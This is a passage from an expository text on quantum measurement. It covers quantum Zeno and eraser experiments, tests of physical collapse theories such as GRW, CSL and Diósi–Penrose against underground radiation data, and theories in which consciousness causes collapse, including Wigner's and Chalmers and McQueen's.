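In *Tracking the dynamics of an ideal quantum measurement*, Pokorny, Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined this interaction more closely with a strontium ion that scatters laser light in only one of three levels. As they turned up the laser power, the chance of scattering rose from 33 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Interference between the scattering level and the other two faded gradually, while a superposition of those two survived. In their model, the off-diagonal entries shrink by a factor of √(1 − P), where P is the chance of scattering. A 33 per cent chance would reduce an entry of 0.48 to about 0.39. The measured process matched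 the model with an average fidelity of 94 per cent.

Ballentine's explanation is harder to apply to an ion that starts in level 2, where it scatters no light. Itano and colleagues found that laser pulses slowed the change in this direction too, and 16 of them reduced the chance of reaching level 1 to about 0.11. The radio waves keep adding a small level 1 part to the ion's state, and the laser light interacts with that part, so the slowing doesn't have to come merely from learning that the ion hasn't moved.

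Some physicists reserve the name "Zeno effect" for experiments with no direct interaction of this kind, though Itano points out that this definition would exclude most, if not all, feasible experiments. Frequent measurements can also speed up some decays rather than slow them down.

### The delayed-choice quantum eraser

In the two-slit experiment, a record of which slit each particle used removes the pattern of stripes, called fringes. In 1982 Marlan Scully and Kai Drühl proposed that erasing this record could bring the fringes back. Kim, Yu and colleagues tested this with pairs of entangled photons in *A Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser*.

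Laser light passed through two slits onto a crystal, which produced each pair of photons in one of two regions, A or B. The first photon went to a detector that moved sideways to record where photons arrived. Its partner travelled about 2.5 metres further and reached one of four other detectors at least 8 nanoseconds later. Detector 3 received partners only from region A, and detector 4 only from region B. A half-silvered mirror combined the routes from both regions before they reached detectors 1 and 2, so a click at either detector didn't show which region the pair came from.

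The table shows what an ideal version would record for 1,000 pairs at each of three positions of the first photon, ignoring how the pattern fades towards its edges.

| Where the first photon lands | Partner at 1 | Partner at 2 | Partner at 3 | Partner at 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position X | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Halfway between X and Y | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Position Y | 0 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |

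Taken together, the first photons show no fringes. Fringes appear only when we select the photons whose partners reached detector 1, or those whose partners reached detector 2. The bright stripes in one group fill the dark gaps in the other, so the total is the same everywhere.

The first detector's record is complete before the first photon's partner arrives, and the later results only let us sort that record. They don't show that what happens to the partner changes what the first photon did in the past, though people sometimes conclude this. We can also do the calculation forwards in time. If the first photon lands at position X, its partner is left in a state that can't trigger detector 2. An influence from the future is logically possible, but we can explain the data without one.

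*Delayed-choice quantum erasers and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox* (2022) says that the eraser has the same mathematical structure as experiments on entangled pairs of the kind Einstein discussed. It also warns that the term "erasure" may mislead, though it says the term makes more sense for this design. The unsorted record has no fringes at any time.

### Which changes need a record?

We can now put the three questions about conventions to these experiments. The table covers the last two.

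| Change | Does it occur when only someone's information changes? | Can a person without the record detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference fades as light or microwaves interact with the system | No | Yes |
| Laser pulses slow an ion's transition | No | Yes |
| A voltage record leads to a new state for a qubit | Yes | No |
| Fringes appear when we sort photon pairs | Yes | No |

A record can still have physical effects if something uses it. In the experiment by Minev and colleagues, the controller used the record to time a pulse, and the pulse changed the atom. No person had to read the record, and knowing what it contained would not have reversed the jump.

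We can't assign a different state from the one we calculate from a voltage record without changing some prediction, and the same is true of the density of the ball in the box. But we can place the cut just after the cavity, the amplifier or the computer that stores the voltage without changing any prediction for these experiments.

The main interpretations all predict these results because they agree about the interaction and the probability of each record. They differ over what the calculated state is. In many-worlds and relational quantum mechanics it is a relative state, in pilot-wave theory it is the conditional wave function, and in QBism it is a person's belief. If consciousness causes collapse, the collapse happens when somebody looks at the data, which is too late to affect these statistics.

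In collapse theories, the random physical process is so rare for a single atom or a few photons that it has no noticeable effect until the signal reaches something much larger. Experimenters therefore have to look for it in larger objects, as departures from the Schrödinger equation.

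## Searches for collapse as a physical process

Collapse theories replace the two rules of quantum mechanics with a single law that applies to every particle at all times. Measurements and observers have no special role in this law. It differs slightly from the Schrödinger equation, so experimenters can test it.

### How GRW makes collapse a law

In the theory that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber published in 1986, a quantum state follows the Schrödinger equation nearly all the time, but each particle also collapses at random moments. A collapse multiplies the wave function by a bell-shaped curve,

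exp(−(q − x)²/2r²)

and rescales the result. Here q is the particle's position, x is the centre of the collapse and r is its width. The centre is random, and is likeliest to fall where the Born rule gives the highest chance of finding the particle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories*, GRW chose a rate λ of 10⁻¹⁶ per second for each particle and a width of 10⁻⁷ metres, about a thousand times the size of an atom.

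At that rate, a single particle collapses on average once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so an experiment on one electron will almost never encounter a collapse. Even a collapse of an electron inside an atom changes the wave function by less than one part in a million, because the curve is nearly flat over so short a distance.

A pointer made of 10²³ particles behaves very differently. Suppose a measurement has left it in the state

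0.6 |pointer left⟩ + 0.8 |pointer right⟩

with the two positions a micrometre apart, or ten times r. Every particle is on the left in the first term and on the right in the second. If any one of them collapses around a point on the right, the whole left-hand term shrinks by a factor of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The entire pointer is then on the right, which happens in 64 per cent of runs. Since a collapse of any particle is enough, the pointer's rate is

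10²³ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁷ per second

and the superposition lasts about 10⁻⁷ seconds. *Models of Wave-function Collapse, Underlying Theories, and Experimental Tests* (2012) calls this amplification perhaps the most important feature of collapse models. It explains why pointers always have a position although electrons often don't.

The left-hand term never disappears completely, because the curve never reaches zero. Supporters therefore have to argue that such a tiny term doesn't amount to a second reading. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of the tails.

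In GRW, the number of displaced particles determines where collapse happens along the chain from system to observer. When a few photons reach the eye, they affect fewer than 10⁵ molecules there, too few for a quick collapse at GRW's rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the collapse further along, where the nerve signal moves about 10¹² ions in the brain. Awareness plays no role in this, and a machine that displaced as many particles would have the same effect. The physicist Stephen Adler wanted collapse to happen earlier, in the eye or in a single grain of photographic film, so he proposed a rate about a billion times higher.

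### CSL and the link to gravity

GRW's rule treats particles as distinguishable, but all electrons are identical, and a quantum state must reflect that. Continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), which Philip Pearle, Ghirardi and Rimini developed around 1990, solves this problem by replacing the sudden collapses with random noise that acts continuously on matter. Some models of consciousness use CSL's equations.

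CSL keeps the parameters λ and r, but its amplification is stronger for compact objects. If 1,000 protons and neutrons are within a distance r of each other and the two terms of a superposition put them in different places, the collapse rate is about 1,000² times λ, rather than 1,000 times λ.

Neither theory explains where the collapses come from. Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose independently suggested gravity. According to general relativity, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places would produce a superposition of two curvatures. Penrose argued that there is then no well-defined way to say how the whole state changes in time, which makes its energy uncertain by some amount E. The superposition should last about

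τ = ħ/E

Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, define E as

E = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(x) δρ(y) / |x − y| d³x d³y

where G is the gravitational constant and δρ is the difference between the two mass densities. For a uniform ball of mass m and radius R, in two places much further apart than R, this comes to about 1.2 Gm²/R. A dust grain with a radius of one micrometre and twice the density of water would stay in such a superposition for about 0.02 seconds. A grain ten times wider would last 100,000 times less.

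The formula fails for point particles, because E becomes infinite and the collapse instantaneous. Physicists therefore spread each particle's mass over a distance R₀. A smaller R₀ gives a larger E and a faster collapse. Diósi treated R₀ as a new constant for experiments to determine, while in Penrose's approach it comes from the particle's quantum state. Diósi also wrote down a full equation for how states change, with random noise in it, while Penrose gave only the estimate of τ, and this difference matters for the experiments.

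### Interference with larger objects

If collapse is real, interference should fail for large enough objects. Suppose an object in two places collapses at rate Λ. The chance that it hasn't collapsed after time t is e^(−Λt), and the off-diagonal entries of its density matrix shrink by the same factor. When Λt is 1, an entry of 0.48 falls to about 0.18, and the fringes fade accordingly.

Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues looked for interference fringes with balls of sodium about 8 nanometres wide in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (2025). Many had more than 7,000 atoms, and their average mass was about 172,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a proton). The balls flew at 160 metres per second through three gratings of ultraviolet light, each with bands 133 nanometres apart. In the first and third gratings, the bright bands ionised the balls, and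 an electric field removed them from the beam. The team moved the third grating sideways and counted the balls that got through. At best, the count rose and fell by about 10 per cent around its average.

Fringes alone don't prove interference, because classical particles flying through several gratings can also make a striped shadow. The team therefore varied the laser power of the second grating. The fringe contrast changed as quantum mechanics predicts and clearly differed from the classical prediction. Balls of 400,000 to a million daltons gave a much higher contrast of 66 per cent, but those fringes aren't evidence of interference because the quantum and classical predictions coincide at those masses.

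Each ball has about 170,000 protons and neutrons in a space much smaller than r, so the CSL rate is about 170,000², or 3 × 10¹⁰, times λ. With GRW's λ, the chance of a collapse during the 12-millisecond flight is about 4 in 100 million. We estimate that λ would have to be around 10⁻⁸ per second, a hundred million times GRW's value, to blur the fringes noticeably. The experiment therefore challenges proposals like Adler's but does not rule out GRW's rate. It is even less sensitive to gravitational collapse, since the Diósi–Penrose formula gives these superpositions a lifetime of about 2,000 years.

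Pedalino and colleagues summarise their result using macroscopicity, a measure for comparing tests on very different objects. Their value is 15.5 on a logarithmic scale, ten times better than the previous record. Within a broad class of changes to the Schrödinger equation, the data exclude those that would destroy an electron's superposition within about 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 90 million years. They think a vertical version of the apparatus could handle a hundred times the mass for a hundred times as long. That would make it about a million times more sensitive, but it would still need to be roughly a hundred times more sensitive to test GRW's rate.

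A loss of interference would be difficult to interpret because stray gas molecules and heat radiation also destroy fringes. Bassi, Dorato and Ulbricht (2023) warn in *Collapse Models* that collapse and decoherence have very similar effects on the density matrix. To attribute the loss to collapse, experimenters would have to show that it depended on mass and separation as a collapse theory predicts, and that it persisted as they improved the vacuum and cooling.

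A large mass alone isn't enough for a strong test, either. *Probing gravity-related decoherence with a 16 μg Schrödinger cat state* (2023) reports a test with a vibrating crystal whose effective mass was more than a billion billion times a proton's. But the two states in the superposition differed by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus, so the test showed only that R₀ is greater than about 10⁻¹⁷ metres.

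### Why collapse should heat matter and make it glow

Collapse also has a side effect that is easier to look for. When a collapse narrows a particle's wave function, its momentum becomes less certain, so the particle in effect receives a small random kick. Over many kicks, the average momentum stays the same but the average energy rises. In GRW, a free particle of mass m gains energy at the rate

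3ħ²λ/(4mr²)

For a proton, this amounts to a warming of about 10⁻¹³ degrees a year. The formula contains λ/r², so tests that look for the kicks set a limit on this ratio, not on λ alone.

The kicks can be much stronger in the Diósi–Penrose model. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* that a gas would warm by roughly 10⁻⁴ degrees per second if R₀ were about the size of a nucleus, 10⁻¹⁵ metres. That is several degrees a day, which nobody observes. But a modified theory could include friction, so that matter warms only up to a certain temperature.

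Radiation is harder to avoid, because accelerated charged particles emit light even if their average energy no longer rises. Experimenters can look for this light without creating a superposition, since the random kicks in collapse models also affect matter that is already in one place. They can put a block of material in a laboratory with very little background radiation and count the photons it emits.

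If the photons' wavelength is longer than a nucleus but shorter than an atom, all the protons in a nucleus emit together, like a single large charge. A germanium nucleus has 32 protons, so it emits 32², or 1,024, times as much as a single proton would. In the Diósi–Penrose model, the emission is also proportional to 1/R₀³, so halving R₀ gives eight times as many photons.

### Four searches for the radiation

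Donadi and colleagues used a germanium crystal 8 centimetres across, shielded by copper and lead, at the Gran Sasso laboratory under a mountain in Italy. The rock reduces cosmic rays by a factor of nearly a million. In about 62 days of measurement, the detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with the 506 that a simulation of known radioactivity predicted.

The model predicts 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ extra events, with R₀ in metres. Penrose's approach suggests setting R₀ to the spread of a germanium nucleus around its place in the crystal, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. The detector should then have recorded about 144,000 extra events. It recorded only 70 more than the simulation predicted, and Curceanu and colleagues do not consider this compelling evidence of a signal. For the model to fit this result, R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the predicted value.

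Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues (2022) searched at lower energies with the Majorana Demonstrator, an array of germanium detectors built to look for a rare nuclear decay. *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* reports no sign of collapse radiation. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) describes a search with a dark-matter detector containing 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. Its analysis was the first to account for the partial cancellation between radiation from electrons and radiation from protons, which occurs at the detector's energies because the wavelengths are about as long as an atom is wide.

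Published values of R₀ use two conventions that differ by a factor of about 2.9. The table uses Diósi's throughout.

| Search | Material | Photon energies | Lower limit on R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso | Germanium | 1,000 to 3,800 keV | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| Majorana Demonstrator | Germanium | 19 to 100 keV | 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| XENONnT | Xenon | 1 to 140 keV | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

XENONnT also improved the limit on CSL by a factor of about 135. GRW's values give

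λ/r² = 10⁻¹⁶/(10⁻⁷)² = 0.01 per second per square metre

The data allow at most 0.0037 at 95 per cent confidence, and GRW's values disagree with the best fit by 9.1 standard deviations. The experiment was the first to exclude CSL with the values GRW originally proposed, assuming the simplest kind of noise.

The fourth search tested an older idea. In 1966 the Hungarian physicist Frigyes Károlyházy combined quantum mechanics with gravity to argue that nobody can measure a length s more precisely than

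Δs = (ℓ² s)^(1/3)

where ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. For one metre, Δs is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ metres. Károlyházy took this to mean that space and time themselves fluctuate, which would gradually destroy superpositions and also shake charged particles. The original model predicted far more radiation than anyone observes. *On the testability of the Károlyházy model* (2023) generalised it by allowing other patterns of fluctuation, which brought it back into agreement with the data.

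The main version of the generalized Károlyházy model had one free parameter left, the distance R_K over which the fluctuations are alike. Earlier data had ruled out values below 0.11 metres. R_K also had to be below 1.98 metres, because otherwise a barely visible disk of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, could stay in a superposition for longer than 0.01 seconds, about the shortest time the eye can resolve. In *Experimental exclusion of a generalized Károlyházy gravity-induced decoherence model*, Bortolotti, Piscicchia and colleagues (2026) analysed 62 days of Gran Sasso data from 2014 and 2015 and raised the lower limit to 4.64 metres, so no value of R_K satisfies both limits.

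The exclusion depends partly on the graphene requirement, which is a judgement about what a successful theory should achieve. The radiation is proportional to 1/R_K², so even at 1.98 metres the model predicts about five and a half times as much radiation as the data allow. Keeping the model would require accepting that barely visible objects can stay in superpositions for longer than the eye's resolution time. FQxI's *What kills Schrödinger's cat?* adds that gravity could still play a role in some other way.

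### Did Gran Sasso rule out Diósi–Penrose?

The Gran Sasso experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's equation, which predicts the radiation, with the value of R₀ that Penrose's approach suggests. It did not exclude Diósi's equation with a larger R₀, and nobody has yet tested Penrose's estimate of τ on its own. After 2021, people sometimes summarized the result as ruling out the Diósi–Penrose model, or even gravity-related collapse in general. Curceanu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the experiment, reject both summaries.

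*Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) had already argued that nothing Penrose proposed had been refuted. The disagreement is about how much follows from τ. Donadi and colleagues reasoned that if superpositions collapse at random times, as radioactive atoms decay, and last for τ on average, then the simplest equation for this is Diósi's, which predicts the radiation. Choosing the simplest equation is a reasonable default, but it is an extra assumption that Penrose never made.

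This defence leaves only one way to test Penrose's proposal. Without an equation, the proposal predicts only how long a superposition lasts, so a test has to put something heavy enough into superposition and measure how long it stays there. In one experiment proposed by Penrose and others, the superposition of a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms would collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Nobody has isolated such a mirror well enough to do this.

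### Which versions survive

A collapse theory can't satisfy these limits by making collapse arbitrarily weak, because it must still explain why visible objects have definite positions. The graphene disk gives a rough minimum collapse rate for CSL too. The table compares that minimum, for a disk of radius 10 micrometres, with the XENONnT limit. All rates are per second, and the last column is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

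| Width r | Highest λ allowed | Lowest λ that localises the disk in 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ m | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ m | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ m | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁹ |

At GRW's localization width, almost no collapse rates are still possible for CSL, and at shorter widths none are. At a width of 10⁻⁶ metres, rates spanning more than four powers of ten are still possible.

Diósi's equation remains viable if R₀ is above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, a few times the size of an atom. The upper limit is less clear. *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model* (2024) found that some macroscopic systems do not collapse effectively in this model. It suggests a maximum R₀ of about 10⁻⁴ metres but describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. Aprile and colleagues give a much stricter maximum of about 10⁻⁷ metres for objects about 10 micrometres in size.

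These limits assume "white" noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. Any noise with a physical source is probably "coloured", meaning that it weakens above some frequency. According to Arnquist and colleagues, theorists usually put this cutoff at 10¹¹ to 10¹² cycles per second. The X-rays in these searches have frequencies above 10¹⁷ cycles per second, so noise with that cutoff would produce almost none of them. It could still localise a pointer.

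Coloured noise is a plausible assumption, and people considered it before XENONnT reported its limit. But it doesn't protect a theory from every test, because experiments with small mechanical oscillators, cold atoms and gravitational-wave detectors look for slower random motion, and interference experiments look for the loss of superposition itself. At GRW's width, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the limit from mechanical tests just below 10⁻⁸ per second, so a coloured version could still have a rate millions of times higher than GRW's. The generalised Károlyházy model has already failed, and so has the coloured version of CSL that makes the same predictions.

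### What a null result or a signal would mean

So far, every search has agreed with the Schrödinger equation. This makes physical collapse less likely, but it doesn't prove the bookkeeping reading. Suppose someone gives collapse theories a 20 per cent chance and thinks the experiments have excluded three quarters of the plausible versions. Bayes' rule lowers that chance to

0.05/(0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 6 per cent

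Many-worlds, pilot-wave theory and QBism all predicted no collapse radiation, so its absence raises the probability of each by the same factor and gives no reason to prefer one to another. The searches also don't test a theory in which collapse happens only in conscious observers, because a block of germanium is presumably not conscious.

A confirmed signal would be much more decisive. If several materials emitted radiation with the predicted spectrum, and interference failed at a matching rate, the Schrödinger equation would be incomplete. Many-worlds and pilot-wave theory in their present forms would be wrong, and it would be hard to maintain that collapse is only a change in someone's description. The materials would radiate whether or not anyone was watching, so collapse would not require an observer.

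Detecting the predicted radiation would still leave an alternative to physical collapse. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that Károlyházy's fluctuations only cause decoherence and never select a result, yet they lead to exactly the same measurable predictions as the corresponding collapse model. Someone could therefore accept the signal as evidence of a new random field in nature and still deny that the field makes the device read 1 instead of 0. But the signal would give physical collapse its first direct experimental support, and collapse would explain both the radiation and the single result.

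## Theories in which consciousness causes collapse

GRW and CSL need no observer, but in another kind of theory, physical collapse happens only when a conscious observer becomes aware of a result. The usual case for this idea is an argument by elimination:

- Collapse is a physical event.
- Unitary evolution never produces it, so something else must trigger it.
- No physical interaction is special enough to be the trigger, because devices, eyes and nerves all consist of atoms that obey the Schrödinger equation.
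- What remains at the end of the chain is the observer's consciousness, so that must be the trigger.

The first premise is false if the bookkeeping reading, many-worlds or pilot-wave theory is correct. GRW's supporters accept the premise, but they think a random physical process is enough to cause collapse. The argument therefore works only for someone who has rejected all these alternatives.

The philosophers Chalmers and McQueen (2021) have developed the idea that consciousness causes collapse in the most detail, in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*. They think it deserves attention because it takes the textbook collapse rule literally, gives a non-arbitrary answer to what counts as a measurement, and would give consciousness a role in the physical world. They don't claim that it is the only option, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds.

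Many physicists dislike the idea that consciousness causes collapse because it seems to require dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Many philosophers reject dualism because they think physics leaves no gap for a non-physical mind to fill. Chalmers and McQueen point out that these objections depend on each other, since a collapse caused by consciousness would be such a gap. They also note that the idea doesn't require dualism, because if consciousness is a complex physical property, a law of nature could make that property cause collapse.

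One can also argue for dualism without collapse. Jeffrey Barrett (2014), in *Quantum Mechanics and Dualism*, finds the beginnings of such an argument in a 1954 letter from Wolfgang Pauli to Max Born. Suppose that the quantum state describes everything physical and always evolves unitarily, but each observer still gets one result. Nothing physical then determines which result the observer gets, so the result must depend on something non-physical about the observer. On this view, the mind has a definite experience but doesn't change the quantum state.

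### Triggering a collapse or steering its result

If a mind does cause collapse, it might only trigger the event, or it might also influence the result. Suppose an observer measures the example state, 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩, and hopes for a 1. If the observer's awareness only triggers the collapse, 1 still comes up in 64 per cent of runs. If hoping also steers the result, 1 comes up more often. Claims that people can influence events by wishing depend on the mind influencing the result, which the argument by elimination does not support.

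In Chalmers and McQueen's main proposal, consciousness only triggers collapse and doesn't influence the outcome. They accept that this gives consciousness "a sort of dice-rolling role", and that people would behave the same way if some physical property of the brain triggered collapse instead. They mention a version in which the experience of making a choice biases collapse towards more intelligent actions. But they don't find it attractive, because it gives up the Born rule, and they think experiments might be able to refute it.

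Steering would also conflict with no-signalling. In the earlier example of two distant particles in the state 0.6 |0⟩ |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |1⟩, the right laboratory has a 64 per cent chance of finding 1, whatever the left laboratory measures. If somebody on the left could get 1 every time by wanting it, the right laboratory would also find 1 every time. The two laboratories could then send messages faster than light.

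### What von Neumann, London and Bauer claimed

Von Neumann didn't write that perception causes collapse, although writers often credit him with the idea that consciousness does. Laudisa finds that he discussed consciousness on only about four of the 445 pages of his book's English edition. There he wrote that perception can't be reduced to the physical environment, but that science must be able to match every perception with a physical process. This is why we can place the cut between the observed system and the observer as far inside the observer's body as we like. In an earlier chapter, he said that the "how" of the transition "remains unexplained for the present".

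Laudisa traces the stronger claim to later commentators. In 1963 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony wrote that von Neumann says "almost nothing" about the observer's consciousness, yet in the same article credited him with the view that minds reduce superpositions. In 1974 the historian Max Jammer concluded that von Neumann thought collapse could happen only in the observer's consciousness, a reading Laudisa says the text doesn't support. Chalmers and McQueen also think von Neumann's wording suggests he was neutral about whether devices or conscious observers trigger collapse.

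In a short 1939 book, Fritz London and Edmond Bauer gave consciousness a larger part, writing of "the essential role played by the consciousness of the observer". French explains in *From a Lost History to a New Future* that for many years readers thought the book restated von Neumann's supposed view. Shimony and the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised it on that basis. But before he became a physicist, London had studied phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that examines how things appear in experience.

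In *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature. A Phenomenological Perspective*, Wiltsche and Berghofer (2026) interpret collapse in London and Bauer's account as a change in the observer's stance, while the physical evolution carries on as before. London and Bauer include the observer in the superposition along with the system and the device. Unlike the device, the observer can reflect on their own state and judge, "I have seen 1." The observer then attributes a new quantum state to the system. London and Bauer wrote that "a mysterious interaction between the apparatus and the object" does not produce this new state.

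Chalmers and McQueen take London and Bauer more literally, because London and Bauer also wrote that nobody would obtain a new state without the observer's "effective intervention". That phrase fits either reading, since attributing a state to something is also an act. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) quotes London and Bauer's reference to "the increase of knowledge, acquired by the observation" and treats their view as essentially the same as QBism. Wiltsche and Berghofer disagree, because they think the quantum state in London and Bauer's account is not one person's set of expectations. Both interpretations are still closer to treating collapse as a change of description than to the idea that a mind acts on matter.

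### Wigner's argument and why he gave it up

Wigner claimed that consciousness causes collapse. In his 1961 article, he imagines a friend who looks for a flash of light. He asks whether the friend saw one, then asks what the friend had felt before that question. The friend replies, "I told you already," and repeats the answer. Wigner concluded that the result had been settled in the friend's mind before he asked, so the friend's observation must have collapsed the state. Otherwise the friend would have been "in a state of suspended animation" until Wigner asked. Wigner would accept a superposition if an atom took the friend's place, so he thought the equations must be different for conscious beings.

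Some of Wigner's sentences suggest that collapse is only a change of description. He wrote that an impression alters the wave function "because it modifies our appraisal of the probabilities" of later impressions. Barrett argues that Wigner nevertheless meant a physical collapse, because Wigner thought experiments could in principle show which systems cause one. We could then check whether those are the systems we ordinarily judge to be conscious.

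The friend's answer is weaker evidence than Wigner thought. Without collapse, the friend would still say "I told you already" in both terms of the superposition. Wigner therefore had to rely on his conviction that a mind can't be in a superposition. He thought denying that the friend had a definite experience came close to solipsism, but supporters of many-worlds accept that the friend has a definite experience in each term.

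*Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy in the Research on the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (Freire, 2005) describes how the proposal led to a long dispute. Léon Rosenfeld, a former assistant of Bohr's, championed three Italian physicists who explained measurement by the way a device amplifies a small signal. Wigner objected that they relied on the word "macroscopic" without defining it. At a summer school in Varenna in 1970, he and one of the Italians, Giovanni Prosperi, agreed that quantum mechanics doesn't apply to some part of the measurement process, but not on which part. Freire thinks Wigner's idea about consciousness led nowhere, but that his willingness to call the problem unsolved helped make it a respectable subject for research.

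The dispute made the physicist John Wheeler wonder whether Bohr had come to agree with Wigner. In 1977 he sent a questionnaire to Copenhagen with boxes marked "yes", "no" and "question ill defined". Bohr's son Aage replied that he didn't think his father had meant that observing a phenomenon affects the processes that produced it.

By then Wigner was changing his mind. According to *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, he advocated the idea until he learned of work by the physicist H. Dieter Zeh on what became known as decoherence. Wigner had described the friend and the laboratory as an isolated system, but Zeh pointed out in 1970 that everyday objects are never isolated from their surroundings. Primas and Esfeld (1997) make a similar objection in *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations of Quantum Theory*, arguing that the version of quantum theory Wigner used is valid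 only for strictly closed systems, which don't exist in nature.

Solipsism also bothered him. *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena. A Critical Study of Physical Interpretations* (2020) quotes his wish for "a less solipsistic theory" and his hope, in 1977, that a deeper theory would "let us admit that the world really exists".

Zeh's point is a good reason not to assign a simple superposition to a friend in an ordinary laboratory. But it doesn't refute the idea that consciousness causes collapse. Decoherence leaves the friend, the laboratory and the surroundings in one larger superposition, and someone could still hold that awareness collapses it.

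### Why a mind can't simply refuse to be in a superposition

Wigner never gave a law for how consciousness collapses a state. The simplest such law would forbid superpositions of conscious states. Whenever unitary evolution was about to produce such a superposition, the brain would jump to a definite state of consciousness, with probabilities given by the Born rule, and whatever was entangled with the brain would jump too.

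Chalmers and McQueen show that this law fails because of the quantum Zeno effect. A sleeping brain that wakes by unitary evolution has to pass through superpositions of "asleep" and "awake". Suppose that after a short time the awake part would have a squared weight of 0.01. This weight grows as the square of the time, so if something checks the brain 100 times along the way, each check has a chance of

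0.01 / 100² = 0.000001

of finding it awake. The total chance is then only about 0.0001. A million checks would reduce it to about 10⁻⁸. Forbidding superpositions altogether has the same effect as checking continuously, so the chance is zero and nobody could ever wake from a nap.

Okon and Sebastián (2022), in *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, raise a different problem for this law. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, a measuring device could never become entangled with it. It would then be unclear how consciousness could collapse the device's state.

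### Chalmers and McQueen's model

Their revised model allows superpositions of conscious states but makes them unstable. It uses the mathematics of CSL, the theory in which random noise continuously collapses superpositions of matter. Philip Pearle, who developed CSL, compared the process to two gamblers who keep tossing a coin for a dollar until one has all the money. If they start with $36 and $64, the first wins everything in 36 per cent of games. Similarly, squared weights that start at 0.36 and 0.64 fluctuate until one reaches 1, with probabilities that agree with the Born rule.

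The general equation for such a collapse is

dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The first term gives the usual Schrödinger evolution. In the other two, A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average in the current state, dW is a random fluctuation, and λ sets the speed of collapse. If the state has a definite value of A, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and only the Schrödinger term remains. In CSL, A is the mass density at each point. Chalmers and McQueen replace it with quantities that describe a state of consciousness.

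One theory in which consciousness causes collapse uses integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. IIT assigns a network a number, Φ, that measures how much more the network as a whole constrains its own past and future states than its separate parts do. Two units that copy each other's state at every step together have a Φ of 1, while two units that don't interact have a Φ of 0. According to IIT, a system is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of any system inside it or any system that contains it.

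Φ measures only the amount of consciousness, and Chalmers and McQueen argue that this isn't enough. They imagine a person in a dark room looking at a screen that is in a superposition of green and blue. Seeing green and seeing blue could have the same Φ. The person's brain would then have a definite Φ, so nothing would collapse, and the person would remain in a superposition of the two experiences.

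They therefore use what IIT calls a Q-shape, short for "qualia shape", which is meant to represent the whole structure of an experience. For a network of n units, it consists of up to 2ⁿ − 1 points, one for each group of units that has integrated information of its own. Each point records how the group's present state constrains the past and future states of the network. The two-unit network has a Φ of 1 both when one unit is on and when neither is, but its Q-shape differs between the two states. In the model, a superposition of different Q-shapes collapses towards one of them, and the more they differ, the faster it collapses.

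This avoids the Zeno problem because collapse takes time. While someone is waking up, the awake part of the superposition can grow before the process removes it. But λ has to fall within a certain range. If it is too large, the Zeno effect returns, and if it is too small, people would spend long periods in superpositions of quite different experiences. In a review of the collection *Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, French objects that choosing λ to fit is somewhat ad hoc. This is true, but GRW and CSL have the same problem.

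A more serious problem is that the model conflicts with Wigner's reason for thinking minds are special, which was that a superposition of conscious states is absurd. Chalmers and McQueen consider what such a state could be like. It can't be like double vision, which is an ordinary experience that people can report. They think it may be a single experience that combines the others in an unfamiliar way and that nobody could notice or describe. They call this "a significant cost", and French calls it the biggest obstacle for any such model.

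The model also has technical gaps. IIT applies to abstract networks, so the model needs a quantum version of it. Existing versions don't yet assign a Q-shape to every physical state. In the current quantum version, a brain with a definite Q-shape might still be in a superposition of different arrangements of matter.

### Testing the model on a quantum computer

If two units that copy each other are conscious, experimenters can test the model without putting a person in a superposition. They can prepare "Schrödinger's dyad", Chalmers and McQueen's name for two such units in a superposition of states with different Q-shapes, and look for interference. If they find it, standard IIT and rapid collapse by consciousness can't both be right.

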